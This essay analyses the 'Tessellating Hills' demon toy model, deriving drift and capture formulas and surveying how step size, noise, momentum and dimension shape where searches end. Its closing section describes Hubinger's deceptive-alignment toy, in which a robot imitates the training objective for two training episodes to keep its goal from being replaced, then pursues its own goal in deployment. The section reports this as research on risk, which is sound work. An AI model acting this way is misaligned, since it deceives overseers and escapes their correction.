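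Kokotajlo read the landscape as many overlapping patterns of hills, each of which grows stronger in one particular direction. If a pattern tends to push the search in the direction that strengthens it, it creates a feedback loop, and if several patterns do this, the one that pushes hardest wins. But the link between direction and strength was built in by hand. Kokotajlo could think of two ways it could arise in a natural search problem. The patterns might be clever enough to detect which directions strengthen them, or a pattern and a direction might happen to match by chance. He did not know how likely either was. He classed the toy as a case of chance, but one "rigged a bit" by the built-in strengthening.

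DaemonicSigil agreed with the summary and called the model "pretty contrived". The run had made DaemonicSigil wonder how often the same thing happens when people train deep networks, but DaemonicSigil conceded that the model was little evidence of how common demons are. DaemonicSigil found it interesting because a demon could form in a situation simple enough to understand completely.

The concession is right, and a short calculation shows how much depends on the factor xⱼ. Suppose every xⱼ in front of a splotch is replaced by 1, with ε left at 0.0025. Even if all 80 waves reach their steepest point along x₀ at the same place, their combined slope averages only about 0.3, which is too little to cancel a forward slope of 1. The landscape then has no valleys, and the search runs forward forever. A large enough ε would create valleys, but they would repeat identically everywhere, so the ground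 would be no harder to cross at step 4,000 than at step 1. The hills must therefore grow if the search is to run freely for thousands of steps and only then meet rising walls.

Still, the design only partly determined the outcome. The formula guarantees that moving along axis 7 strengthens splotch₇, and likewise for the other fifteen. But whether splotch₇ pushes the search along axis 7 depends on randomly drawn wavenumbers and on where the search is. The design therefore supplies one half of Kokotajlo's chance match and leaves the other to chance. It also makes a match likely, because there are sixteen patterns and each can grow in either direction along its axis. In a natural problem, both halves would have to come from the problem itself.

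## Why the sideways motion feeds itself

Wentworth ended *Demons in Imperfect Search* by asking whether the instability behind demons can be quantified and which parameters matter. *Tessellating Hills* charts the instability's growth and explains it in words but gives no rate. A short calculation gives the rate for a landscape with one side coordinate and one wave. The calculation is new, with no published version to check it against, so the main steps appear in full.

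The cut-down landscape is

L(x, y) = −x + ε y sin(kx + my)

Here x is the direction of progress, like x₀ in the full version, and y is the only side coordinate. The wave has wavenumber k along x and m along y. The phase φ = kx + my gives the search's position on the current hill, and K² = k² + m² measures how tightly the ridges are packed.

The calculation leaves out the noise and makes the steps infinitely small, a limit called gradient flow. Each variable then moves at a rate equal to minus its slope:

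dx/dt = 1 − ε k y cos φ

dy/dt = −ε sin φ − ε m y cos φ

Since φ is k times x plus m times y, its rate follows from these two:

dφ/dt = k − ε K² y cos φ − ε m sin φ

### The drift across one hill

While the hills are low, the search crosses one after another. Each hill pushes it sideways in one direction on the way up and in the other on the way down. These pushes would cancel if the search spent equal time on both sides, but it climbs more slowly than it descends, so the push on the way up lasts longer and outweighs the other.

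The drift is proportional to y² because it is the product of two effects that are each proportional to y. Higher hills push harder, and they also increase the difference between the two crossing times.

To get the exact rate, weight each sideways push by the time the search spends at that phase. To first order in ε, the time per unit of phase is

(1/k) × [1 + (ε/k)(K² y cos φ + m sin φ)]

Multiplying this by dy/dt and adding up over a full cycle of φ, with y held fixed, gives a sideways shift of −(πε²m/k²)(1 + K²y²) per hill. But y isn't quite fixed. It wobbles during the crossing by (ε/k)(cos φ − m y sin φ), which slightly changes the height of the hill along the way. Putting this wobble into the term −ε m y cos φ adds another −πε²m/k². A crossing takes a time of about 2π/k, so the average drift is

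**average dy/dt ≈ −(ε²m/2k)(2 + K²y²)**

The bracket is always positive, so the drift never changes sign. If k and m are both positive, y always drifts downwards. A search that starts at positive y therefore returns to the axis, crosses it and continues into negative y, where the hills grow with every step. The slant of the ridges determines which side of the axis this growth occurs on. With the wave sin(x − y), where m is −1, it occurs at positive y.

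The 2 in the bracket starts the drift at y = 0, where the hills have no height. Further out, the y² term dominates and y grows faster than exponentially. Taken literally, the formula implies that y reaches infinity in a finite time.

The search needs a forward slope along x₀ to keep crossing hills, and DaemonicSigil described the demon as feeding off this large slope. But a steeper slope weakens the sideways drift at this stage. If the forward slope doubles, the search crosses each hill in half the time and the hill disturbs its speed half as much, so the sideways shift per hill falls to a quarter.

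### The same landscape without the growing hills

Removing the factor y gives a control:

L(x, y) = −x + ε sin(kx + my)

The same averaging now gives a drift of −ε²mK²/(2k), which does not depend on y. The search still moves sideways because it spends longer on the uphill side of each ridge, but its drift rate is constant. With k = m = 1, the two landscapes have the same drift at y = 0. At |y| = 10, the drift is 101 times as fast as at y = 0 with growing hills, and unchanged in the control.

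The feedback also needs slanted ridges. With m = 0, the ridges lie straight across the path, the formula gives no drift, and the search only wobbles from side to side. With k = 0, the ridges run parallel to the path, so the search never crosses them as it advances. It slides sideways into the nearest trough and continues forwards at full speed. The Alignment Newsletter described the hills of the full landscape as valleys along each side axis that get steeper with distance. This description leaves out the slant, without which the steepening does not produce the feedback.

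### When a groove captures the path

The averaging assumes that φ keeps running through complete cycles. It does as long as the forward term k in dφ/dt is larger than the most the hills can subtract, about ε|y|K². When ε|y|K² reaches k, the phase can stop advancing, and the search then runs along the trough between two ridges instead of crossing them.

In the trough φ is constant, so y changes by −k/m for each unit of x. Only the part of the forward slope that points along the trough moves the search, so x advances at m²/K² of its free rate. With k = m = 1, the trough runs at 45 degrees, and both x and |y| grow at half the free rate. With k = 2 and m = 1, x slows to a fifth of its free rate, while |y| grows twice as fast as x. The trough leads outwards and gets deeper on the favoured side, but on the other side it leads back towards the axis and gets shallower until it no longer holds the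 search.

The value of ε makes an enormous difference to how soon this happens. These figures are for k = m = 1, with no noise:

| | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift at y = 0, per unit of time | 0.000006 | 0.01 |
| Drift at \|y\| = 2.4 | 0.00004 | 0.07 |
| \|y\| at which a groove captures the path | 200 | 5 |
| Distance along x from y = 0 to capture | About 250,000 | About 140 |

Physicists call a similar effect directional locking. *Structural Transitions and Dynamical Regimes for Directional Locking of Particles* (2011) describes systems in which a force drives particles over a repeating surface, and some or all of them move along one of the surface's symmetry directions even though the force points elsewhere. Experimenters first observed this by driving colloids, tiny particles suspended in a liquid, at various angles over a square pattern of light. Such a regular surface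 is equally rough throughout, so a particle's motion along the locked direction does not strengthen the locking.

Simple averaging also breaks down when capture occurs. In *Gradient Systems with Wiggly Energies and Related Averaging Problems*, Menon (2002) studied gradient flow on a smooth surface covered in fine ripples, which other researchers had proposed as a model of how certain crystals change structure. Menon noted that the classical theory of averaging does not cover this problem at all, because for a sizeable set of positions the fast motion does not visit the whole ripple. *On a computational approach for the approximate dynamics of averaged variables* studies one of Menon's two-dimensional examples numerically and finds three zones. In the one-wave landscape, the line ε|y|K² = k similarly separates the region where the search samples every part of each hill from the region where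 it stays in one trough.

### Why one wave cannot stop the search

A captured search still moves. It can stop only where both slopes are zero. The slope along x is zero where ε k y cos φ = 1, and the slope along y is zero where sin φ = −m y cos φ. Together these give sin φ = −m/(εk). A sine never exceeds 1 in size, so no such point exists if m is not zero and ε is below |m/k|. The wavenumbers in *Tessellating Hills* are whole numbers up to 2, so the smallest nonzero value of |m/k| is 1/2, far above either value of ε in the table.

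The same conclusion follows from the geometry. A single wave makes long, straight troughs, and on the favoured side each trough deepens without end. A second wave with a different slant can cross a trough and divide it into separate pits.

More side coordinates give the search more directions in which to escape. Suppose each side coordinate y has its own wave, sin(x − y), multiplied by y. After the first capture, the search moves at 45 degrees and x advances at half its free rate. The search still crosses the ridges of the other waves, so a second coordinate can grow until its groove captures the search too. The search also stays in the first groove, so x slows to a third of its free rate. With sixteen such grooves, x would still advance, at one-seventeenth of its free rate. A pit that closes off all 17 directions generally needs at least 17 waves with independent directions, and the original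 landscape has 80 waves.

### Whether this explains the original run

One wave of height 1 is far too slow to explain the chart in *Tessellating Hills*. At ε = 0.0025, it would take about 250,000 units of x to reach capture, but the original run could cover only about 1,000.

Noise alone moves each side coordinate by about 2.4 in the first 2,500 steps of the original run, which shortens the wait. Even from 2.4 on the favoured side, a single wave still takes about another 63,000 units.

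The other waves make up most of the difference. K² is 2 in the example but averages about 34 in the full landscape, because each wave has 17 wavenumbers. The drift is also proportional to the square of a wave's height, which averages 2, and each wave pushes all sixteen side coordinates, not just the one that strengthens it. Extending the formula to every wave that varies along x₀, and ignoring interference between waves, gives a typical drift of about 0.016 per unit of x₀ once each side coordinate has reached 2.4. At that rate a coordinate moves another 2.4 in about 150 units, or 750 steps, and the drift speeds up as it moves. The original run shows rapid growth from about step 2,500, so the timing is about right. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the pushes on a coordinate can be positive or negative and their sum varies between landscapes.

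Noise alone doesn't explain the later stall well. By step 4,000 it would have moved the search only about 12 units from the axis, but the hills typically don't become steep enough to cancel the forward slope until about 126 units from the axis.

### Selection or the first suitable ridge

Feedback alone does not establish selection, because a single pattern can strengthen itself with no rival, as the one-wave calculation shows. Wentworth's account also requires patterns to compete. DaemonicSigil intended the toy to include this competition, and wrote that a splotch that steers the search towards its own strengthening "will be selected for". The alternative to selection, raised in the comments on *Demons in Imperfect Search*, is that the search gets caught by the first sufficiently big ridge it meets.

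This competition matters less in the formula than in the fable. Before capture, the patterns often reinforce one another. A large x₇, whether positive or negative, makes the waves of splotch₇ push harder on every side coordinate, because the push depends on the square of x₇. Patterns oppose each other where their waves push the same coordinate in opposite directions. The coordinate then moves in the direction of the larger total push, which may come from many weak waves.

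Which side coordinate runs away first depends on noise as well as on the height of its wave. If two waves have the same wavenumbers but are tied to different side coordinates, and both coordinates are already well out on their favoured sides, the time each coordinate needs to run away is roughly proportional to 1/(h²y), where h is the height of the wave and y is the head start. Doubling the height makes a coordinate run away four times as fast from the same place, but it will still run away second if noise has given the other coordinate more than four times the head start.

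### A rerun with one side coordinate

A reader of *Tessellating Hills* reproduced the effect with a single side coordinate, so that the landscape could be drawn as a surface with the path plotted on it. The rerun kept most of the original settings, including the random seed (1729), but raised ε from 0.0025 to 0.10. According to the formula, this makes a single wave's drift 1,600 times as fast, so capture can happen within a short run.

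With one side coordinate there is only one splotch, so it cannot have outcompeted any others. DaemonicSigil at first worried that the result meant the model did not rely on selection. They then tried a few other seeds, found that some, such as 1725, showed no demon-like behaviour, and concluded that selection was probably still at work.

A reply in the thread disputed this, arguing that seed 1725 was special because its ridges lay exactly at right angles to x₀, and that such an arrangement probably becomes exponentially less likely as dimensions are added. It also reported that in a longer run with this seed, progress dropped sharply after about 15,000 steps. It proposed that the search gets caught on the first ridge that is not at right angles to its path, without any serious selection.

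The calculation supports part of this argument. Ridges at right angles to x₀ have m = 0, so the formula gives them no drift. A wave with n side coordinates has a 1 in 5ⁿ chance of being aligned this way, which is 1 in 5 for one side coordinate and about 1 in 150 billion for sixteen.

Noise may also be enough to explain the late slowdown. In this version it moves y by about 0.14 per step, so y will typically be about 17 from the axis after 15,000 steps. With ε = 0.10, a wave of height 1 with k = 1 and m = 0 stops x at |y| = 10, so noise can carry the search out to high walls without feedback or selection. The rerun with seed 1729 has the same problem, because a groove with k = m = 1 captures the path at |y| = 5, and noise typically moves y that far in about 1,250 steps. A stall in this version is therefore weaker evidence of feedback than the stall in the original run.

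However, exact right angles probably don't explain most quiet seeds. Even with one side coordinate, all five waves have m = 0 in only 1 landscape in 3,125, yet DaemonicSigil found quiet seeds after only a few tries. Waves with opposite slants may nearly cancel each other's drift. A wave with k = 0 can also hold y in a trough that runs parallel to x, and 58% of landscapes with one side coordinate contain such a wave. While the hills are low, this hold is stronger than the drift, because the hold is proportional to ε and the drift is proportional to ε².

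Neither side of the exchange had the evidence it needed. Quiet seeds show that some landscapes capture the search sooner than others, but both explanations predict this. The seeds don't show whether a search with several patterns available ends up with the best one.

### A rerun with a thousand side coordinates

Another reader had asked whether the effect would survive in 10,000 dimensions, where local minima trap a search less easily. Ulisse Mini ran the closest test about two and a half years after the original post, using 1,000 side coordinates instead of 16 and 10,000 steps instead of 5,000. Mini thought the search appeared to be heading towards a minimum, but was unsure whether the settings needed adjusting at this scale.

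In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) instead wrote that the result looked very different from the original and weakly suggested that more dimensions reduce demon formation. He also called the original scenario extremely unnatural and noted that 1,000 dimensions is still vastly fewer than any realistic deep learning system has.

The settings matter more than either reading allows. Adding coordinates while leaving ε and the step size alone changes two other things about the test:

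- **Steepness.** At the same distance from the axis, the combined sideways slope is about eight times as steep as with 16 side coordinates. It matches the forward slope at a distance of about 4 instead of 32, and noise alone covers that distance in about 400 steps. Because every gradient step has the same total length, x₀ then slows down whether or not a demon has formed.
- **Ridge spacing.** The typical distance between neighbouring ridges shrinks from about 1.1 to 0.14, which is less than one step of 0.2. A search that turns to follow the slope of one wave may jump straight over the trough that would have captured it.

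The first change could make a search look stuck when it isn't, and the second could prevent a capture that smaller steps would allow. A single run with both changes is weak evidence for either Mini's reading or Pope's.

### An experiment that could separate the two readings

The published code uses a single seed to generate both the landscape and the noise, so changing the seed changes both. A better experiment would use separate seeds, build perhaps a hundred landscapes, and run the search on each with a hundred different noise sequences. If the same pattern captures the search in almost every run on a given landscape, the landscape determines the winner, whereas if the winner changes with the noise, chance events early in the run matter more.

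The random draws fix the height and wavenumbers of each wave before the search begins. The researcher could therefore also use the drift formula in advance to estimate how strongly each splotch pushes its own coordinate outwards, and rank the splotches from strongest to weakest. Among sixteen splotches, a winner picked without regard to strength would have an average rank of 8.5. Selection for strength should bring the average much closer to 1.

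In the control, replacing each factor xⱼ with 1 removes the feedback but also makes the hills lower than those the original search reached. Replacing it with 2.4 instead fixes the hills at about the height of those the original search had typically reached by step 2,500. The side coordinates should then drift at a roughly steady rate, apart from noise. If they still accelerate and x₀ still stalls, the feedback is not the cause.

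A high rank for the winner would still leave one ambiguity, because a stronger pattern also tends to capture the search sooner. It might win only as the first sufficiently big ridge. Testing this requires two patterns that pull the same coordinate in opposite directions, for example

L(x, y) = −x + ε y [A sin(x − y) + B sin(2x + y)]

The wave with height A pushes y upwards and the wave with height B pushes it downwards. With A = 2 and B = 1, the formula gives a net upward drift at every value of y where it applies. Swapping the heights makes the net drift downward at all of those values. The researcher would start the search at many values of y, including some on the side the weaker wave pushes towards, and repeat each start with different noise. If the stronger pattern is selected, the search should usually finish on the stronger wave's side, even when it starts on the weaker wave's side.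 If the first suitable ridge determines the outcome, the search should usually finish on the side where it began.

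## How step size, noise and dimension change where a search ends

The search in *Tessellating Hills* stalled under one particular update rule. On the same landscape, a search with different steps or noise could have ended somewhere else.

### Plain steps and fixed-length steps

DaemonicSigil's fixed-length rule gives x₀ a smaller share of each step as the sideways slopes steepen. If the sideways slopes have combined size S and the slope along x₀ is −1, each step moves x₀ by 0.2/√(1 + S²), which is about 0.02 at S = 10. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 would move x₀ by 0.2 regardless of S.

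Both rules step in the same direction from any given point. Without noise, and with small enough steps, they follow the same path at different speeds. A chart of x₀ against step number can therefore show a slowdown even though the path is unchanged, while a chart of x₀ against sideways distance would look the same under both rules.

The paths separate when the steps are longer. A plain step at S = 10 moves the search sideways by 2, which may carry it over several ridges. A plain search also cannot settle in a valley if the curvature of the floor (the rate at which the slope changes) is more than 2 divided by the step size, because each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects. For a step size of 0.2, the limit is 10. Where hills grow with distance, the curvature eventually exceeds any such limit, so a plain search cannot settle in the valleys far out unless it shortens its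 steps.

### Long steps over small ripples

The tilted sine wave with a = 2 has a curvature of √3 at each valley floor, so gradient descent can settle there only with a step size below about 1.15. Iterating the update rule shows that with step sizes between that value and about 1.77, a search near the floor keeps hopping from side to side without leaving the valley. With longer steps, it can overshoot the hilltop on the right and escape a valley that would trap a search with smaller steps indefinitely.

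Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied this effect on a smooth function covered in tiny ripples. The ripples' height and width are both proportional to a small number ε, so their slopes stay large however small ε becomes. A search with steps much shorter than ε ends in one of the many tiny valleys. Steps longer than ε but short relative to the scale of the smooth function make the search chaotic. With the shorter of these steps it wanders within one tiny valley, and with longer ones across the whole landscape.

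No randomness enters the rule, yet over a long run the search visits places as if it were noisy. For a smooth part f₀ and a step size η, the probability of finding it at x is roughly proportional to

exp(−2f₀(x) / (ησ²))

where σ² is the variance of the ripple's slope. In one test, Kong and Tao used f₀ = x⁴/4, the ripple ε sin(x/ε) with ε at one millionth, and η = 0.1. The variance is then 1/2, and the formula puts the search within 0.6 of the true minimum about 95% of the time. It has ignored the tiny valleys and found the bottom of the smooth bowl, though only approximately.

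The proof of the probability formula assumes that f₀ is strongly convex (a single bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and that the ripple slopes vary equally in all directions. The proof of chaos covers only one dimension. Kong and Tao also constructed cases in which the search can only settle at a fixed point, even with long steps. In a small network with 16 hidden units, trained to predict aerofoil noise, a learning rate (the step size in network training) of 0.02 produced the wandering, while a rate of 0.0005 led to a local minimum.

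The hills in *Tessellating Hills* are mostly wider than the search's steps, so the search follows them instead of skipping over them. The hills also grow, which violates the condition that the ripples look much the same everywhere.

### How long noise takes to cross a hill

Random noise gives a search with short steps another way out. Physicists describe the wait with Kramers' law, the subject of a review titled *Kramers' law* (2011). Let D be the strength of the noise, defined so that noise alone would spread the search's position with a variance of 2D per unit of time. For a barrier of height B in one dimension, the mean wait is about

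(2π / √(c₁c₂)) × exp(B/D)

where c₁ is the curvature at the valley floor and c₂ the size of the curvature at the hilltop. The formula holds when the noise is weak compared with the barrier.

On the tilted sine wave with a = 2, the barrier to the right is 1.37 and both curvatures are √3:

| Noise strength D | Mean wait before crossing to the right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 56 units of time |
| 0.2 | About 3,400 |
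| 0.1 | About 3.2 million |
| 0.05 | About 2.9 trillion |

The first row is only a rough guide because its noise is not weak compared with the barrier of 1.37. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) derives the same exponential dependence for a particle in a double well. The barrier to the left is 7.65, so crossings in that direction are far rarer. Even at D = 0.5, the formula gives about 290,000 crossings to the right for every one to the left. Noise therefore moves the search roughly where its designer wanted, as long as the hills are low.

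Step size also affects the wait. If each gradient contains a random error of variance v, a step size s produces noise of strength D = sv/2. With v = 1, a step size of 0.4 gives D = 0.2 and a wait of roughly 8,600 steps. Halving the step size lengthens the wait to about 16 million steps.

Taller hills make the wait longer. At a = 5 the climb is 7.06, and at D = 0.2 the mean wait rises from 3,400 units of time to nearly 3 quadrillion. The same arithmetic explains why the ball's wait in Wentworth's fable comes to exceed the lifetime of the stars. A modest increase in the height of the walls is enough to cause this, even if the noise doesn't weaken.

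In one dimension, a fixed-length rule moves the search back towards the floor by the same amount per step on gentle and steep slopes, so the exponent in the escape time depends on the distance to the hilltop instead of its height. That distance is 2.09 at a = 2 and 2.74 at a = 5, and it never exceeds π, so a taller hill adds little to the escape time. In 17 dimensions height matters, because steep sideways slopes take up most of each step, so we cannot tell from the one-dimensional formula whether the stall in *Tessellating Hills* is permanent.

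### Annealing, restarts and momentum

Simulated annealing gradually weakens its noise, and Kramers' law limits how fast the noise can fall. For a reasonable chance of crossing a barrier B within a time t, the noise strength D must be at least about B divided by the natural logarithm of t. For B = 1.37 and a million units of time, that is about 0.1. If the barriers grow along the way, the schedule hinders the search, because the noise is weakest when the barriers are highest.

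Restarting from random points avoids the wait, but a start has to land in the central valley. On the one-dimensional Rastrigin function, that valley takes up about 9.8% of the range from −5.12 to 5.12, so ten or so random starts usually suffice. The valleys combine independently across coordinates, so in ten dimensions the chance per start falls to about 1 in 12 billion. On the landscape of *Tessellating Hills*, a partial restart takes much less computation. Setting the sixteen side coordinates back to zero while keeping x₀ removes every hill and loses almost no progress. But the researcher has to know which coordinates are the side ones, and in a real network they aren't labelled.

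Momentum adds a fraction of the previous move to each new one, so a search that has been descending can continue uphill. On the tilted sine wave with a = 2 and a step size of 0.1, a search that starts at rest at x = 2 and keeps 80% of each move turns back at about x = 6.7, short of the hilltop at 7.33. If it keeps 90%, it passes the hilltop on its ninth step and keeps going. Balancing the energy gained and lost per period suggests that hills with a above about 6 will stop even the 90% search.

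Noise can still help a search with momentum escape a local optimum, and *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) covers the escape law for this case. But momentum does not depend on what lies beyond a hill, so it can carry a search off a cliff as well as across a gap.

### Noise that changes the objective

The noise in *Tessellating Hills* has the same strength everywhere and in every direction, unlike the noise in neural network training. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of training examples. The size and direction of the error in this estimate depend on the data and the current parameters.

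Uneven noise can change where a search spends its time. A random walker that takes long steps on one side of a room and short steps on the other will spend more time on the short-step side, even if the floor is level. Someone who knew only where the walker spent its time might conclude that the floor sloped.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, worked out this apparent slope. They treated training as a continuous process and assumed that it reaches a unique steady state, a fixed distribution over parameter settings. They then defined a function Φ that is lowest where the distribution is densest. The process minimises

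average of Φ − (η/2b) × entropy

where η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads. Φ equals the original loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. When it isn't, the search's favourite places can differ from the minima of the loss that supplies its gradients. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch widens the difference.

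In the small image-classifying networks they measured, only about 0.3% to 2% of directions had appreciable noise. They also trained a tiny network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow, regular components in the movement of its weights, which pure random jitter would not produce.

One toy example uses two variables and a function Φ with two wells, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), plus a force that pushes the search round in circles. The search gathers in the wells when this force is absent and circles the saddle between them when it is strong. However, the example adds the circular force by hand, and a force that circulates can't be the slope of any loss function. The example illustrates the kind of motion that uneven noise is supposed to cause, but it doesn't derive that motion from noise.

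The theory also assumes that the circular force neither gathers the search nor spreads it out. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that real training uses discrete steps and few passes through the data, so it may stop well short of a steady state. The tilted landscapes have no steady state, because the search can always go further down.

### Convergence to a maximum

Stochastic gradient descent can settle at a local maximum of the loss when the noise is uneven and the steps are long. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the loss xw²/2, where w is the only parameter and x is a random data point that equals 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, which has its maximum at w = 0.

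Each update multiplies w by 1 − λx, where λ is the learning rate. At λ = 0.8 the factor is either 0.2 or 2.6. These average 1.4, so the average value of w grows by 40% per step. But two steps, one with each factor, multiply w by 0.52, so a typical run shrinks towards zero. The average grows because of a few runs that draw many 2.6s. In 2,000 simulated runs, the distribution of w concentrated at the maximum, w = 0, as expected from the theory.

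For this data, the maximum can trap the search at learning rates between 0.5 and about 1.28. At lower rates the search escapes, and at higher rates it may not stay even at a minimum. The trap also requires the noise to vanish at the maximum, which happens here because every data point's gradient is zero at w = 0. The noise in DaemonicSigil's landscape never vanishes, so this kind of trap cannot form there.

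Ziyin and colleagues added a w⁴/4 term to create two proper minima at about ±0.71. No run converged to either, although many started nearby. In a separate two-variable construction with noise along only one axis, the search tended to end in sharp minima rather than flat ones, which contradicts the idea that noisy training always favours flat regions.

Ziyin and colleagues also built a network with a single hidden neuron and contradictory labels. With a learning rate of 0.001, every run reached the lowest loss, 2.25, while at 0.1 all 1,000 runs went to a saddle with a loss of 2.5. Training diverged at a learning rate of about 0.11, with almost no warning in the loss. They describe all their constructions as simplistic and far from practice. As indirect evidence, they point to large networks that still have downward-curving directions at the end of training, but those networks may still have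 been escaping a saddle when training stopped.

*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) finds that over a long run the search visits some set of local minima exponentially more often than any given set of maxima or saddles. Its distribution resembles that of a physical system whose temperature equals the step size. This result need not conflict with the convergence to a maximum in the example of Ziyin and colleagues, because that search also escapes the maximum when the steps are short enough. Azizian and colleagues agree with Chaudhari and Soatto that the most visited place need not be the global minimum of the loss, because its position depends on the statistics of the noise.

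### Searching with a cloud of points

An evolution strategy evaluates many random variations of the current parameters and moves towards the ones that score well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examines a version in which the variations form a cloud of fixed width σ around the current point. The method improves the average score over the cloud instead of the score at its centre, so it favours solutions that still work after small random changes.

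They compared it with a gradient follower on five two-dimensional landscapes, where higher scores are better:

| Landscape | Wide cloud | Gradient follower |
|---|---|---|
| Donut: a peak with its top cut down to zero | Centres on the hole, where the score is lowest | Stops at the edge of the hole |
| Narrowing Path: a ridge that rises and narrows | Stops partway along | Follows the whole ridge |
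| Fleeting Peaks: small peaks before the highest area | Passes over the small peaks | Sticks on the first one |
| Gradient Gap: a zero-score strip across a rising slope | Crosses the strip | Stops at the strip |
| Gradient Cliff: the same slope with nothing beyond the edge | Stays on high ground | Stays on high ground |

A gradient follower with enough momentum crossed the gap but also ran off the cliff. The wide cloud distinguished the gap from the cliff because some of its points had already sampled the other side. No method did best on every landscape. On Fleeting Peaks, a cloud of width 0.16 reached the highest area, one of width 0.048 moved from peak to peak and got stuck on the last, and one of width 0.002 behaved like the gradient follower.

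Lehman and colleagues then tested networks of about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated walking robot. They took ten similarly performing networks from each of three training methods and applied 1,000 random changes to each network. Networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from a genetic algorithm or a gradient-based method. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, dispute the distinction between evolution strategies and finite differences and offer a proof that the motivations behind the two methods converge. The toy results are compatible with a more limited version of that claim, since a very narrow cloud and a gradient follower behaved alike.

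Averaging over a cloud of width σ multiplies the sine wave by exp(−σ²/2) and leaves the steady tilt unchanged. For a = 2, any width above about 1.18 reduces the effective ripple below 1, and every valley disappears.

Growing hills are harder to remove. For the landscape with one side coordinate y and the wave y sin(x + y), the same averaging multiplies the growing part of the hills by exp(−σ²), so a width of 1.2 reduces it to about a quarter. The hills still grow in proportion to y, and with ε = 0.0025 the path gets caught in the groove at a sideways distance of about 840 instead of 200. When hills grow without limit, a fixed cloud, fixed noise and fixed momentum only delay the capture.

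### What more dimensions change

A search in many dimensions can end in a poor minimum even when most flat points are saddles, which is the usual reason for expecting fewer traps in large networks. The Rastrigin function is an example. Within its usual range, each axis has 11 valley floors and 10 hilltops, so in n dimensions there are 21ⁿ flat points, of which 11ⁿ are minima. In ten dimensions, only about 0.16% of flat points are minima, but gradient descent with short steps almost always ends in a poor one because it slides off the saddles into one of the many minima. A low proportion of minima makes the search safe only if those minima are good or hard to reach.

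The Griewank function, another standard test, behaves in the opposite way:

f(x) = 1 + (1/4000) Σ xᵢ² − Π cos(xᵢ/√i)

The Griewank function has a broad bowl like Rastrigin's, but it multiplies its cosines instead of adding them. In one dimension it has 191 minima between −600 and 600, according to MathWorld, with the global one at zero. In *A Note on the Griewank Test Function*, Locatelli (2003) observes that as the dimension grows, the number of minima increases exponentially, yet the global minimum becomes easier to find with repeated random starts.

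Schönenberger and Beyer, in *Success Rate of Evolution Strategies on the Multimodal Griewank Function*, give part of the explanation. A squared cosine averages 1/2, so far from the centre the product of N cosines that creates the ripples typically has a magnitude of only √(1/2ᴺ), which is 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.03 in ten and about 10⁻¹⁵ in a hundred. As N grows, the ripples fade and the function there becomes, in effect, a smooth bowl. The ripples are stronger near the centre, where several cosines can be close to 1 at once.

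In experiments with evolution strategies on a version whose waves all have the same length, the success rate rose from five dimensions upwards and reached 100% at 100 dimensions. On the standard version, the success rate rose up to about 30 dimensions, but with large populations it fell slightly at 100 dimensions and above. Schönenberger and Beyer could not explain every such exception with their model. Locatelli proposed modified versions that stay difficult in many dimensions, so high dimension alone did not make the original easy.

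*Tessellating Hills* adds its waves together, as the Rastrigin function does. If each side coordinate keeps the same typical size, adding coordinates makes the combined hills higher, whereas the Griewank function's hills fade, which makes it easy.

The argument about saddles has a different gap, because counts of minima and saddles leave out grooves that capture the path. Such a groove is not a flat point, since the search keeps moving along it. The counts also describe random flat points, whereas a feedback loop leads the search towards unusual places. Extra dimensions add more ways out of a pit, but also more patterns that could start a loop. The 1,000-dimension rerun cannot show which effect is larger, because its steps were longer than the spacing of its ridges.

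### Measurements on language models

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) measures how the loss landscape of language models changes during training by plotting the loss along the direction in which the parameters move. The landscape sharpens until the loss starts falling more slowly, at roughly steps 4,000 to 8,000, and then flattens considerably. Both changes are more pronounced in larger models.

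The first half of this sequence resembles the toy, in which walls steepen and progress then stalls, but the second half differs because the toy's walls stay high once the search is stuck. Sharpening followed by a slowdown is not enough to identify a demon, because long steps across an ordinary steep valley could produce the same sequence.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) trains models of 170 million parameters and plots the loss along a random direction at different points in training. It finds that sharpness is extremely high early in training, when a large learning rate without enough warm-up (a gradual increase in the rate) causes sudden jumps in the loss or stretches without progress. This matches the curvature limit for plain gradient descent. A longer warm-up remedies the problem, and no feedback loop is needed to explain why.

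Kong and Tao cite 2018 work by Draxler and colleagues suggesting that neural network landscapes contain few substantial barriers. If that is true of large models, traps like the valleys of the tilted sine wave should be uncommon in them. But a slice along one direction can miss barriers in the others. Detecting hills that steepen along the path would require following the same sideways directions through training, recording whether movement along them makes them steeper, and repeating the run with different noise.

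## Toy models that contain an explicit second objective

Each landscape so far has a single loss function and contains nothing that can pursue its own goal. Two small toy models of deceptive alignment contain a second goal, which researchers wrote in explicitly. They show what a system with such a goal would do during training if it could foresee the consequences. They don't show whether training ever produces such a system, and the evidence on that comes from networks whose internals researchers have examined.

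### Two corners and five episodes

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible, but the robot's mesa-objective is to reach corner B, at the top right. The robot goes through two training episodes and then three deployment episodes, in which its parameters no longer change. If it makes a wrong move in training, the base optimiser replaces the robot's mesa-objective with the base objective, and the robot heads for A from then on.

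The robot knows all these rules and wants to reach B in as many of the five episodes as possible. It has three options:

| First training episode | Second training episode | Three deployment episodes | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A (goal replaced) | A, A, A | 1 |
| A | B | A, A, A (goal replaced) | 1 |
| A | A | B, B, B | 3 |

The robot does best by going to A twice and then switching, which makes its training record identical to that of a robot that really aims for A.

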